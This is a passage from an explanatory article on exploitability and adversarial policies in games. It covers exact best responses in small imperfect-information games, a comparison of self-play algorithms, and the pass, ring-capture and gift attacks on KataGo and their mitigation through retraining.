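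The same calculations led to a proof about ordinary Dark Hex. Rudolph and colleagues found a deterministic policy for the first player whose expected payoff is exactly 1 against an opponent that moves at random. Since a random opponent plays every legal line with some probability, even one losing line would have made the average less than 1. The policy therefore beats every possible opponent, and its exploitability from that seat is zero. A long match against a random player would not have proved this, because a losing line might not have come up.

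Exact methods have not moved far beyond these games. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes three-by-three abrupt Dark Hex and the same version of Liar's Dice as the largest sizes for which its authors could feasibly run the calculation.

The agent, as well as the game, can make the exact value hard to compute, because the agent must be queried at every information set. This is practical for a network that answers almost instantly, like the one in *NashDreamer*, which uses Rudolph and colleagues' program for phantom tic-tac-toe. An agent that searched for one second before each move would need 69 days to answer for all six million information sets.

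### A comparison of seven training algorithms

Rudolph and colleagues built their program to test whether ordinary reinforcement learning in self-play works in games with hidden information. Many researchers believed it fails because the two sides can keep adapting to each other without approaching an equilibrium, so they had designed special algorithms based on methods with convergence guarantees. The evidence for these algorithms came mostly from exact exploitability in tiny games such as Leduc and from matches in larger games.

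Rudolph and colleagues object to both kinds of evidence. Match results can mislead when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. An agent does well in Leduc by learning precise probabilities at a few information sets that it meets repeatedly, whereas a large game requires reasonable play in situations the agent has never seen. The objection to Leduc also applies when it is used to test a learned best response.

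They compared seven algorithms:

- PPO, which Gleave and colleagues used to train their adversaries, and the similar PPG and MMD are general policy gradient methods. All three also reward the policy for staying partly random.
- R-NaD also learns by self-play with a term that stabilises the policy, but updates it by a less common rule.
- NFSP trains a best response to the average of its own past policies.
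- PSRO keeps a pool of policies, finds an equilibrium among them, and trains a new best response to that equilibrium.
- ESCHER adapts counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), the standard method for solving poker games, to neural networks.

Each algorithm was trained on each game with 50 combinations of settings, using three random seeds per combination. The best five combinations for each algorithm and game were then rerun with ten new seeds each. The first round had 5,250 runs and the second had 1,750, each lasting ten million steps. All 7,000 runs together took over 345,000 hours of processor time.

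The three general methods produced the least exploitable agents, with roughly equal results. NFSP and R-NaD matched them in a few cases but usually did worse. ESCHER was not competitive in any game, and PSRO did well only occasionally, in ordinary Dark Hex. Matches between the trained agents gave much the same ranking.

PSRO depends on learned best responses, which its results suggest are hard to train in a limited number of steps. In the four board games, at least half of the settings produced agents with an exploitability of 0.98 or more, where 1 is the maximum. Allowing each response 20 times as many training games made the results worse, probably because the total of ten million steps then left too few rounds to build a useful pool.

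Even with exact best responses, fictitious play, the method behind NFSP, still had an exploitability of 0.19 in abrupt Dark Hex after 512 iterations. An improved form of CFR reached 0.001 within the same number of iterations.

The weight on the reward for randomness was an important setting for the general methods, which did best on average when it was between 0.05 and 0.2. Popular software libraries set it between 0 and 0.01 by default, so the methods may have looked poor in earlier papers because researchers used settings designed for games against a fixed environment.

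The experiment is strong evidence that well-tuned general methods can compete with specialised ones, but Rudolph and colleagues do not claim that this holds in general. Four of their five games are quite similar. They tested only one algorithm from each specialised family, although dozens of variants exist, and all the algorithms seemed likely to keep improving beyond ten million steps.

### Learned and exact responses in 2025 and 2026

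Fast exact calculations make it possible to test learned opponents in games with about 29,000 times as many information sets as Leduc, but recent studies have mostly used these calculations instead of learned opponents. In *NashPG*, a study of a new policy gradient method, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) calculate exact exploitability wherever existing software can do so, and train a PPO opponent only in larger games. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly uses exact best responses in small, randomly generated games and a trained opponent in two-player video games. Neither study shows how closely the two methods agree, because neither uses both on the same game.

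Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026) compare learned winnings with exact ones in *AlphaExploitem*. Their agent, tested in Leduc and the even smaller Kuhn poker, remembers earlier hands against the same opponent and adjusts its play. In Leduc, it won about 1 big blind per hand from the simple players it had trained against, twice as much as an earlier design without this memory. Against unfamiliar players in Kuhn poker, its average winnings hardly rose during training, but its winnings as a share of the exact maximum that could be won from each player rose steadily. The gains had come against players from whom even the best opponent could win little, so they barely affected the average in chips. Whether a learned opponent appears to improve can therefore depend on whether its winnings are averaged in chips or as percentages of the maximum.

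This agent has a harder task than an adversary trained against one victim, since it must work out during play which opponent it is facing. Its shortfall from the exact maximum includes what it loses while identifying its opponent, so it doesn't measure how loose an ordinary adversary's bound would be.

Rudolph and colleagues came close to directly comparing approximate and exact exploitability in the larger games. To check their version of MMD, they measured its agents' approximate exploitability at about 0.14 in phantom tic-tac-toe and 0.20 in abrupt Dark Hex, close to the 0.15 and 0.20 that MMD's developers had reported in 2023. Two teams using the same approximate measure therefore got similar results. Rudolph and colleagues did not report exact values for the same agents, although their own program could have calculated them in a minute or two.

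## Attacks on chess and Go agents

In chess and full-size Go, researchers have no exact value to compare an adversary's results with. An adversary that wins most of its games still proves that its victim is exploitable. Two teams independently trained such adversaries against strong Go programs.

### AlphaZero

Timbers and colleagues attacked their own copies of AlphaZero with approximate best response. In the 2022 version of their paper, the only chess opponent is a player that moves at random, so their results give no bound on the exploitability of a strong chess program.

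In Go, Timbers and colleagues attacked two versions of AlphaZero, each using 800 simulations per move. One had learned to predict the final result of each game. The other had learned partly from its own estimates 25 steps later, and it won about 77% of its games against the first. The adversary won roughly 40% of its games against the stronger version and 20% against the weaker one. The team concludes that the weaker version was less exploitable, but the win rates do not establish this. Both are below 50%, so if the adversary played each colour equally often, the lower bound is zero for both versions.

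The adversary's win rate rose greatly when it trained against AlphaZero with gradually increasing search. Timbers and colleagues describe the new win rate as around 90%. Wang and colleagues, citing the graph in the same paper, give 90% against AlphaZero without search and 65% against AlphaZero with 800 simulations. A 65% win rate implies an exploitability of at least 0.15. The earlier bound of zero was due to the adversary's training rather than the victims' strength.

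The strength of these copies of AlphaZero is uncertain because they never played a human. Wang and colleagues estimated it by linking them to human players through other programs. Depending on the program used, the estimates for AlphaZero at 800 simulations ranged from about 300th in the world to slightly better than Lee Sedol, the champion who lost to an earlier DeepMind program in 2016. The lowest estimate relies on GnuGo, an old program that plays like a weak amateur. GnuGo is rated 2,099 points below AlphaZero, which corresponds to winning about one game in 177,000, so small errors in the rating model could change the estimate a lot.

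### The pass adversary

Wang and colleagues chose KataGo because it was the strongest Go program available to the public, and they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. They estimate that it plays like a weak professional without search and is superhuman beyond 128 visits per move. At 512 visits, they estimate its rating at more than 600 points above the best human's, which would mean winning about 97% of games against that player.

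Their first adversary trained only against KataGo without search. Training took the equivalent of 20.4 days on one V100 graphics processor, or 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. The adversary then won 1,047 of 1,048 games against the strongest KataGo network, which also played without search.

A game of Go ends when both players pass in succession. Under computer rules, each player then scores a point for every stone they have on the board and for every empty point that only their stones enclose. An empty area that touches stones of both colours counts for neither player.

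Several of the attack's developers belong to FAR AI, whose page *Pass attack* explains how it works. The adversary secures one corner and scatters weak stones across the rest of the board, an area that KataGo surrounds. KataGo could easily capture these stones, but it passes first, and the adversary ends the game by passing too. The adversary scores its corner, while KataGo gets nothing for its much larger area because the weak stones are still there.

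In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost in 247, and won the three in which it did not pass. After its last move in each game, its network put its chance of winning above 99.5% and predicted a win by about 135 points on average. In fact, it was one move away from losing by an average of 86 points. The adversary's much smaller network predicted the results almost perfectly, so these positions are not inherently too hard for a neural network to judge.

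An earlier version of KataGo, from about a quarter of the way through its training, had an even cruder form of the weakness. Without search, it lost every game to a program that played random legal moves, except that it passed in reply to a pass whenever doing so would win the game.

A little search stops the attack, because KataGo then considers what would happen if both sides passed. Even when the adversary modelled KataGo's search exactly, its win rate fell from 88% at 8 visits to 8% at 16, and it could not exploit KataGo at 32 visits or more. Wang et al. (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs*, originally reported a win rate above 80% against KataGo with near-superhuman search. The lower figures come from when they later repeated the tests with settings closer to those of real matches.

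### The dispute over scoring

Some Go players objected that KataGo had really won these games. Human players remove dead stones (those their owner could not save) before counting the score. By that convention, the adversary's scattered stones would come off the board without KataGo having to spend moves capturing them, and KataGo would win easily.

This objection would be serious if KataGo had been playing by one set of rules and the team had scored the games by another. Exploitability is how much a policy loses in a particular game, and changing the scoring changes the game. A win due only to such a mismatch would not be evidence about KataGo's exploitability in either game.

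Wang and colleagues reply that KataGo was playing by the rules they used for scoring. KataGo's network receives the rules as part of its input and was trained on many variants. The team used a variant of the Tromp-Taylor rules, which are the standard computer rules, and this variant was at least as common in KataGo's training as any other. David Wu, KataGo's creator, estimated that it made up a few per cent of the training data, or as much as 10% to 20% if rule sets that differ only in details that should not matter here are included. The team also turned off KataGo's optional features for playing people, including one that encourages it to pass once a game is nearly over.

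The variant automatically removes dead stones surrounded by stones that the opponent could never capture, even if their owner passed on every turn. KataGo passed before its own stones were that secure.

KataGo's behaviour with search is further evidence that it was making a mistake when it passed. By the human convention it was winning, so if it had been following that convention, it would have kept passing however far ahead it searched. But the attack stopped working as soon as KataGo searched far enough ahead to reach the result of two passes.

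The adversary's 99.9% win rate therefore gives a valid lower bound of almost 0.5 on the exploitability of KataGo without search under computer rules. Under human rules, KataGo would have won the same games, and the bound would be zero. The objection is correct that the attack is little evidence of how KataGo would do against people, who normally play against it with search turned on and agree on which stones are dead.

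### How the ring capture works

To stop the pass attack, Wang and colleagues altered KataGo so that it could pass only when passing was safe. The pass adversary then lost all 1,000 of its games, which confirmed that passing had caused KataGo's earlier losses. The team trained a new adversary against the altered program and called it the cyclic adversary because it wins by capturing a ring of stones.

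In Go, connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. When the opponent fills the last liberty, the whole group comes off the board. In FAR AI's *Game analysis*, Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player on the team, goes through a typical game against the altered KataGo at 1,600 visits:

1. The adversary plays poor moves from the start. By move 9, KataGo estimates its own chance of winning at over 90%, and a strong human in its place would also have a large advantage.
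2. At move 20, the adversary begins to build a small group in one quarter of the board. By normal standards the group is dead. Elsewhere, the adversary plays close to the edges and leaves the centre to KataGo.
3. KataGo's stones around the small group gradually join up into a ring. From move 74, the adversary uses its apparently dead stones to help surround the ring, which takes more than 100 moves.
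4. Until move 189, KataGo could still save the ring with a simple move and win by a huge margin. It plays elsewhere, and the adversary's next move makes the capture unavoidable.

The game lasted another 109 moves, and the adversary won by 83.5 points. Pelrine thinks even someone who had played Go for only a few months might have found the saving move.

*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, an essay on how humans can carry out the attack, describes the same failure to respond to danger. It advises starting to fill the liberties of the AI's surrounding group even if a count suggests the race to capture is hopeless. The AI will usually play elsewhere, often making the slack moves of a program that evaluates itself as far ahead.

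In games it loses to the adversary, KataGo typically puts its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game. Often this estimate falls only one move before the adversary captures the ring. By then the adversary has given up most of the rest of the board, so KataGo would win easily if the ring survived. KataGo overestimates the ring's safety, perhaps because its network counts the same liberties more than once, as Wu suspects.

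Search corrects this error only when it looks far enough ahead to reach the capture, because it uses the same network to judge the position at the end of each line. In one game at 4,096 visits, KataGo's estimate of its chances of winning fell from 91% at move 248 to below 1% at its next turn, and was back above 99% by move 254. The estimate fell, rose and fell again between moves 266 and 272, and the adversary captured the ring on the following turn. The two sides were fighting a ko at the time, in which they take turns recapturing the same point, so the fate of the ring may have seemed to depend on who won the ko.

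The cyclic attack does not depend on the scoring dispute, because the captured stones leave the board during play. The margins are also very large. FAR AI's *Cyclic attack* lists eight games against KataGo at ten million visits per move. The adversary won six by 89.5 to 167.5 points and lost two by 127.5 and 282.5. The losses are heavy because the adversary has little else on the board if the capture fails.

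Against KataGo at 8,192 visits, the adversary won only on boards of at least 12 by 12, where it builds rings. Its results therefore give no positive lower bound on KataGo's exploitability on the popular 9-by-9 board, where that exploitability could be large or small.

Before it turned to rings, the adversary had another way to win. After about 220 million training steps, it was already beating a version of KataGo that played without search. It lured KataGo into forming a large group with few liberties and surrounded the group with many small threats. This method almost never worked against KataGo at 4,096 visits. It also worked less well than the adversary's previous methods against a very early, weak version of KataGo. Pelrine's analysis suggests that the weak version did not see the trap, but made many unnecessary defensive moves when it was ahead, some of which happened to save the group.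 From about 270 million steps, the adversary relied mostly on rings.

### The effect of more search

The table shows the finished cyclic adversary's results against the original KataGo, without the restriction on passing. The bounds assume that the adversary played each colour equally often and do not account for sampling error.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate | Lower bound on exploitability |
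|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 1,000 | 100% | 0.50 |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% | 0.47 |
| 1,000,000 | 50 | 82% | 0.32 |
| 10,000,000 | 50 | 72% | 0.22 |

The adversary used 600 visits per move throughout, so at the highest setting KataGo examined more than 16,000 times as many positions. Giving the adversary more than 600 visits did not help it and may have made it slightly worse.

The falling win rate does not prove that KataGo becomes less exploitable as it searches more. The adversary was trained against KataGo at up to 131,072 visits but tested against it at up to ten million. It also predicted KataGo's moves as if KataGo did not search, and these predictions become less accurate as KataGo searches more. An adversary trained against KataGo at ten million visits might win more than 72% of games, but training it would take an extremely large amount of compute.

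Wang and colleagues therefore tested the effect of more search directly on positions from lost games. Pelrine picked ten games that KataGo had lost at 1,600 visits to an earlier version of the adversary. In each game, he found the last position from which KataGo could still have won, and the team ran KataGo on that position with more visits.

| Visits | Positions in which KataGo preferred a winning move |
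|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 of 10 |
| 5,000 | 2 of 10 |
| 50,000 | 5 of 10 |
| 100,000 | 5 of 10 |
| 250,000 | 7 of 10 |
| 500,000 | 8 of 10 |

More search helped KataGo avoid these particular mistakes. The sample is small, and Pelrine chose positions in which some moves were clearly right and others clearly wrong.

Further training taught the adversary to set deeper traps, which take more search to find. The team compared 25 of the earlier adversary's wins with 25 of the finished adversary's wins against KataGo at ten million visits. The average number of moves between KataGo's last chance to avoid the capture and the capture itself rose from 6.4 to 8.4. The gap was only three moves in six of the earlier games, but it was at least five in all of the later ones.

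The team then took five positions from games that KataGo had lost at a million visits and gave it a billion visits for each. It still chose a losing move in all five, so the weakness persists at about a hundred times the search that programs use in typical computer tournaments. Because the positions came only from lost games, they do not show how often a billion visits would fail in ordinary play. Unlimited search would eventually lead to perfect play, but Wang and colleagues conclude that search makes KataGo more robust without being a practical solution on its own.

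The bounds at high visit counts are probably loose. The adversary lost nine of its 50 games at a million visits, and in five of those it had reached a winning position and then let the ring escape. When the team had the adversary simulate KataGo's search instead of assuming that KataGo would not search, it found the right move in all five positions. In three of them, simulating 100 visits or fewer was enough. If it had won all five games, its win rate would have been 92% instead of 82%. Simulating 100 visits would add about 60,000 visits to each of the adversary's moves, far fewer than KataGo's million.

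### Beating KataGo and losing to beginners

The cyclic adversary is a poor Go player. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it by 36.5 points with Black and by 65.5 with White. In a month of public play on KGS, an online Go server, it played more than 2,300 games and reached a rank of around 17 kyu, a beginner's level. The pass adversary is even worse. FAR AI's *Human games* records two losses to an amateur on the team, by 314.5 and 253.5 points on a board with 361 points.

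The results form a cycle in which the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and beginners beat the adversary. This shows that the adversary wins by exploiting a specific weakness in KataGo, and that KataGo's high rating did not predict its performance against this opponent.

These human games were an imperfect test because the adversary still predicted its opponents' moves as if they were KataGo. A correct model of a human opponent might have made it stronger. Wang and colleagues doubt that this would have helped much, since the adversary also does badly against some other versions of KataGo. They suspect that it has specialised in the versions it trained against.

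### Other programs and human attackers

Wang and colleagues tested the cyclic adversary against two other strong Go programs without training it further. It won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo. Both programs used enough search to beat KataGo at 128 visits in most games, so the team considers them superhuman at these settings.

The lower bound on exploitability is zero for both programs, because the adversary's win rates against them are far below one half. Its few wins are still surprising, because it plays like a beginner and even the best humans almost never beat these programs. The adversary was also at a disadvantage, because it planned every move as if its opponent were KataGo.

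People have transferred the attack more successfully. Pelrine studied the adversary's games and learned to build and capture rings. On the KGS server, he won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a version of KataGo that other people ran. It was the strongest program on the server at the time. He had no computer help during the games, according to Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot*.

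Pelrine's games also give a lower bound on JBXKata005's exploitability. He won 93% of them, but because there were only 15, the 95% confidence interval for his win rate starts at about 68%. If he played the two colours about equally often, this supports a lower bound of 0.18. The calculation also assumes that the games were independent, which is doubtful because he could learn from each one.

Pelrine then gave JBXKata005 a head start of three, five and finally nine stones, and won each time. With a nine-stone head start, a human professional would beat practically any opponent. Pelrine also beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits per move. The KataGo network in that game was newer than the one the adversary had trained against.

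In the four games that Wang and colleagues illustrate, including the nine-stone game, the program resigned after losing its ring. Nobody had to score the board, so these results cannot be due to computer scoring rules. Other players have since used the same method to beat KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai.

Wu already knew that Go programs misjudged rings. In *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, a Go forum discussion, he recalls testing Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and probably a third program, MiniGo, around 2020 or 2021, and finding the problem in all of them. But rings are very rare in normal games, and nobody knew that an opponent could reliably make KataGo build one. Enthusiasts and professionals had practised against KataGo and analysed their games with it since 2019, yet as far as Wang and colleagues know, none had exploited the weakness.

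## What retraining the agent does to the measure

Developers can respond to a successful attack by training the agent to resist it. This changes the agent's policy, so it produces a new victim with its own exploitability. The bound on the old victim V remains true for anyone who still runs the old version. For the retrained victim V′, the same adversary A gives a separate bound:

exploitability(V′) ≥ u(A, V′) − v.

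If A now loses every game, the right-hand side is negative and the bound is zero. This would happen whether V′ had become almost perfect or had only learned to beat A. To show that retraining reduced the agent's exploitability, researchers would need an upper bound for V′ that is below the lower bound for V, but nobody has a useful upper bound for a strong Go program.

Retraining can even make an agent more exploitable. The rock-paper-scissors agent from earlier, which favours rock, loses an average of 0.3 a game to an opponent that always plays paper. Suppose its developers train it against that opponent until it plays scissors with probability 0.6 and the other two moves with probability 0.2 each. It would then lose an average of 0.4 a game to an opponent that always plays rock.

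| Opponent always plays | Result against the original agent | Result against the retrained agent |
|---|---|---|
| Paper | +0.3 | −0.4 |
| Rock | −0.1 | +0.4 |
| Scissors | −0.2 | 0 |

The old adversary now loses heavily, even though the agent's exploitability has risen from 0.3 to 0.4. The adversary plays paper, which would break even against a perfect agent, so it does worse against this flawed one.

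Training a new adversary against V′ is a better test. Training can start from the old adversary's network (fine-tuning) or from a network that has not yet learned the old attack.

### KataGo's training on ring positions

Since mid-December 2022, KataGo's official training run has started a small share of its self-play games from positions where a ring attack is already under way. At first the share was 0.08%, and the positions were written by hand to imitate the original cyclic adversary. According to Tseng and colleagues, the share grew to a few tenths of a per cent as Go players found other kinds of ring and KataGo's developer, David Wu, added them.

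The original adversary won 97.3% of its games against the June 2022 network at 4,096 visits per move. Wang and colleagues found that it won none of 50 games against a May 2023 network at 32 visits, and about 6% of 2,050 games when KataGo played without search. The May 2023 network was also larger and had trained for longer, but the adversary's win rate began to decline steadily after the ring positions were introduced, which suggests that those positions caused the decline.

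Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned the adversary against the retrained networks for the equivalent of 1,155 days on one V100 graphics processor, about half as long as its original training. FAR AI's *Early adversarial training* reports that the adversary won 188 of 400 games (47%) against the May 2023 network at 4,096 visits and 7 of 40 at 100,000 visits. It still won by capturing a ring, but now built the ring around the middle of one side of the board instead of in a corner.

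A 47% win rate still gives a lower bound of zero if the adversary played both colours equally often. A second copy of the same KataGo network would give the same bound by winning half its games. The evidence that the weakness remained is that KataGo was still losing large rings, which the win rate alone does not show.

### The gift attack

Tseng and colleagues attacked a KataGo network from December 2023 that had trained on ring positions for a year. They started one adversary from an early checkpoint that had not learned to capture rings, and it found a different weakness. This gift adversary won 91% of its games against KataGo at 512 visits, although its training used 6% as much computation as KataGo's.

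The attack depends on two features of Go. A group that encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, can never be captured. The positional superko rule also forbids any move that would recreate an earlier position of the whole board. The adversary sets up a dead group with one eye and a particular arrangement of stones beside it. KataGo then unnecessarily adds a stone there, and the adversary captures two stones. KataGo would normally take one stone back, but the superko rule forbids it, and the adversary uses the time to make a second eye, which makes the group permanently safe.

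FAR AI's *Positional adversarial training* describes a game in which KataGo's estimated chance of winning was 98% by move 24. KataGo began giving away pairs of stones at move 206, at first harmlessly. A gift at move 344 saved the adversary's group at the top of the board, another at move 366 saved one on the left, and the adversary won by 10.5 points. KataGo had trained with superko rules, and its network receives an input that marks the moves they forbid. Giving away the stones would not have helped KataGo even without those rules.

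The gift adversary was much less effective against older networks of the same design, although Wu found that they misjudged the same positions. He thought the adversary had probably specialised in steering the December 2023 network into those positions. Its win rate against the older networks therefore did not show that they had the same flaw.

### Larger rings

The December 2023 network was also still vulnerable to ring attacks. Tseng and colleagues fine-tuned a cyclic adversary against a series of KataGo networks released between August and December 2023. This "continuous" adversary won 65% of games against the December network at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536. It built almost the same shape inside the ring every time. Tseng and colleagues suspect that training had left fewer ways to attack KataGo.

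Wu added positions from both new attacks to KataGo's training in February 2024. By May, the continuous adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen to 3%, and the gift adversary lost all 200 games at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues then trained a "big" adversary, which captures larger rings, against the May 2024 network. This adversary won 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536. They stopped training it while its win rate was still rising, because KataGo was by then searching so much that games took a lot of compute.

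The bounds below assume that each adversary played both colours equally often and do not allow for sampling error.

| KataGo network | Adversary | Adversary last trained against | KataGo's visits | Win rate | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Original cyclic | June 2022 | 4,096 | 97.3% | 0.47 |
| May 2023 | Original cyclic | June 2022 | 32 | 0% | 0 |
| May 2023 | Fine-tuned cyclic | May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% | 0 |
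| December 2023 | Gift | December 2023 | 512 | 91% | 0.41 |
| December 2023 | Continuous | December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% | 0.15 |
| May 2024 | Gift | December 2023 | 512 | 0% | 0 |
| May 2024 | Continuous | December 2023 | 4,096 | 3% | 0 |
| May 2024 | Big | May 2024 | 4,096 | 75% | 0.25 |
| May 2024 | Big | May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | 0.06 |

At 4,096 visits, the best lower bounds for the four networks are 0.47, 0, 0.15 and 0.25. Each comes from a different adversary, so they do not show that KataGo's exploitability fell sharply and then rose. The true exploitability of the May 2024 network lies between about 0.25 and 0.5, a range that includes every possible value for the June 2022 network.

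The big adversary also won 35% of games against the December 2023 network at 65,536 visits, while the continuous adversary won 27%. The adversary trained against a later network therefore did better than the one trained to beat the December network and its immediate predecessors.

Pelrine reproduced all three attacks by hand against the December 2023 network. He managed the gift attack only when KataGo did not search, and several attempts at 256 and 512 visits failed. The continuous attack took him more than 20 attempts at 512 visits. The big attack worked at 4,096 visits after two failures. These records are too poor to give a positive bound, but they confirm that a person can exploit the weaknesses without a computer's help.

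### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's developers added new positions only after someone had found a new attack. Tseng and colleagues automated this process, starting with the June 2022 network and the original cyclic adversary. In each round, they trained the victim to beat the latest adversary, froze it, and then trained the adversary to beat the new victim. They repeated this nine times.

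During the victim's training, 18% of its games were against the adversary and the rest were self-play to preserve its general strength. The victim learned only from its own moves, so a self-play game provided twice as much data as a game against the adversary. As a result, about 10% of the data came from games against the adversary. In preliminary tests, a share of at least 20% often made the victim much weaker at ordinary Go, while 5% or less slowed its progress against the adversary.

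With 256 visits, each victim soon won more than 95% of games against the adversary it was training on, and it usually beat the earlier adversaries too. But few victims reached 100%, even though the adversaries played badly by normal standards.

Tseng and colleagues tested the ninth victim against the ninth adversary, which no victim had trained against, and two others that had never played the earlier victims. The atari adversary is named for leaving many of its stones in atari, where the opponent could capture them on the next move. Its training started from the same early checkpoint as the gift adversary's. The stall adversary, whose training started from the original cyclic adversary, passes for its first few moves. All three win by capturing rings.

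| Opponent | Ninth victim's visits | Opponent's win rate | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ninth adversary | 4,096 | 59% | 0.09 |
| Ninth adversary | 65,536 | 42% | 0 |
| Atari adversary | 512 | 81% | 0.31 |
| Atari adversary | 4,096 | 4% | 0 |
| Stall adversary | 512 | 91% | 0.41 |
| Stall adversary | 4,096 | 5% | 0 |
| June 2022 KataGo network | 4,096 | 66% | 0.16 |

A new adversary is a better test than an old one, but it can still miss a weakness. At 4,096 visits, the ninth adversary won most of its games, while the atari and stall adversaries almost always lost. On the results of those two alone, the victim would have looked secure at that setting.

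Retraining made the victim much better against ring attacks, but the last row shows that it also made the victim worse against the June 2022 network from which the process started. That network beat the ninth victim in about two thirds of games when both used 4,096 visits. This gives a higher bound than the ninth adversary does at the same setting, even though the original network was playing ordinary Go.

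The stall adversary's 91% win rate depends on one of KataGo's settings. When the adversary passes as Black at the start of the game, KataGo could pass too and win on komi, White's extra points, but the setting prevents this. Tseng and colleagues report that the attack no longer works as Black when the setting is off. An adversary that lost every game as Black could win at most half its games overall, so the lower bound on exploitability would be zero. Tseng and colleagues expect that if they had trained the adversary with the setting off, it would have found a different ring attack.

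### Victims that only looked robust

Three of the nine adversaries, those from rounds 5, 6 and 8, struggled against their intended victims once the victims used 16 or more visits. Anyone who had stopped after one of these rounds could have reported that the victim had withstood a new attack trained specifically to beat it.

The table gives the cost of each round in GPU-days and the most search that the adversary faced in training.

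| Round | Training the victim | Training the adversary | Victim's highest visits in adversary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 238 | 1,024 |
| 2 | 16 | 439 | 1,024 |
| 3 | 10 | 273 | 256 |
| 4 | 8 | 1,195 | 256 |
| 5 | 12 | 862 | 32 |
| 6 | 38 | 304 | 16 |
| 7 | 20 | 491 | 64 |
| 8 | 32 | 308 | 16 |
| 9 | 85 | 1,005 | 512 |

The ninth adversary, which trained for longer than most, beat these three victims even at 4,096 visits. The victims had not changed since their own adversaries failed against them, so their exploitability was the same and only the lower bound on it had risen.

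Short training may explain the failures in rounds 6 and 8, where the team deliberately limited training to around 230 million steps, but not the failure in round 5, where the adversary trained for 862 GPU-days, longer than in six of the other rounds. Tseng and colleagues think these adversaries got stuck on a poor strategy, but they also consider it possible that the three victims required more training to exploit, since the adversary improved faster in round 9 than in rounds 5, 6 or 8.

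Round 7 shows that the result can depend heavily on when the adversary's training stops. The team planned to stop after 200 million steps, but at 190 million the adversary's win rate began to climb noticeably faster, so they continued to 372 million. If the improvement had begun slightly later, they would have missed it and might have counted the seventh victim as robust.

The adversary's starting point also matters. Tseng and colleagues once started an adversary from the June 2022 KataGo network and trained it to beat that same network. Its win rate stayed flat for 50 million steps, by which point their other adversaries had made clear progress.

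### The rising cost of attacks

The new attacks can also be read as a sign that KataGo is improving, since each successful attack takes more work. Wang and colleagues found that fine-tuning an adversary against the May 2023 network took more computation for each gain in win rate than attacking the June 2022 network had. They thought that much more adversarial training might make exploiting KataGo require an impractical amount of computation. *Beyond the Board*, a summary of Tseng and colleagues' work, likewise reports that the new attacks required more computation than those on an undefended KataGo.

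The nine rounds provide some support for this. The first adversary took 238 GPU-days to reach a victim with 1,024 visits, while the fourth took 1,195 GPU-days to reach one with 256. In total, training the adversaries took 18 times as much compute as training the victims.

The compute needed to train each new adversary did not rise consistently. Tseng and colleagues believe that 420 of the 1,195 GPU-days in round 4 were unnecessary, because the adversary could have skipped training against an intermediate version of the victim. The ninth adversary reached 512 visits in less time than the fourth had needed to reach 256, although its victim had been through five more rounds of defensive training. The big adversary faced a newer network than the continuous adversary did, but needed only 293 GPU-days of fine-tuning, compared with 1,098. Tseng and colleagues attribute the difference to the continuous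 adversary's long curriculum and to chance, not to the networks.

After 500 GPU-days of training, the atari adversary was winning over 60% of games against the ninth victim at 256 visits, sooner than the original adversary had learned to exploit the undefended network. Its progress then stalled at higher visit counts, where the original adversary had quickly begun to win. The defence therefore seems to have helped most when KataGo searched a lot.

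The retrained networks seem harder to exploit with the methods researchers have tried, which is a practical benefit to their users. But their exploitability may not have fallen, because it measures how much a best response wins, regardless of how much computation it takes to find. The computation measured so far is also only what particular attempts used, and a better method might need far less.

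### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu says that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the ring positions it used to get wrong, because it has trained on many more examples. But he calls the underlying problem "still unsolved". Rings can differ in size, the number of liberties each group has, the kinds of eyes they contain and whether a ko is involved. There are too many combinations to cover with examples, so he expects the network will still misjudge some large ring in an unusual configuration.

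Retraining KataGo to judge most ring positions correctly may do little to reduce its exploitability. If it judged 99% of them correctly, but an opponent could reliably steer the game into the other 1%, a best response would still win nearly every game.

KataGo has changed considerably since the last of these attacks. In May 2024 its developers began releasing a larger and stronger type of network, which Tseng and colleagues did not test because doing so would have required more work on their software. According to the update log on the KataGo training site, the first official release to support transformers, the type of neural network behind modern language models, followed in July 2026. The main training run began switching its self-play to them in late August. By mid-September, the developers considered them stronger than all earlier models but thought training problems were still holding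 them back.

Switching to a transformer does not by itself remove the weakness, since Tseng and colleagues' transformer-based Go agent also lost to a ring attack. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2025) reports that a network combining transformer layers with conventional ones handles circular patterns better. According to Tseng and colleagues, an earlier version of that work tested the network on ring positions from Wang and colleagues' games and found it more robust but still vulnerable. That test used fixed positions, so it does not show how the network would do against an adversary trained to beat it.

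No one appears to have published an attack, successful or not, on a KataGo network released after May 2024. The figure of 0.25 applies only to the May 2024 network, so the best available lower bound on the current networks' exploitability is zero. The training site rates each network by its games against a variety of other KataGo networks to avoid rock-paper-scissors effects. None of these opponents is an adversary trained to exploit KataGo.

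The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 in an exhibition match in July 2026. He had a two-stone handicap, which put his estimated chance of winning at 99% at the start of the deciding game. He won that game by concentrating on territory instead of fighting. His victory surprised many experts, some of whom had thought a human might need six stones. However, it gives no positive lower bound on KataGo's exploitability. If perfect play wins for the side with the handicap, as the 99% estimate suggests, KataGo could have lost all three games without making a mistake that changed a result.

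## Why self-play can leave a strong agent exploitable

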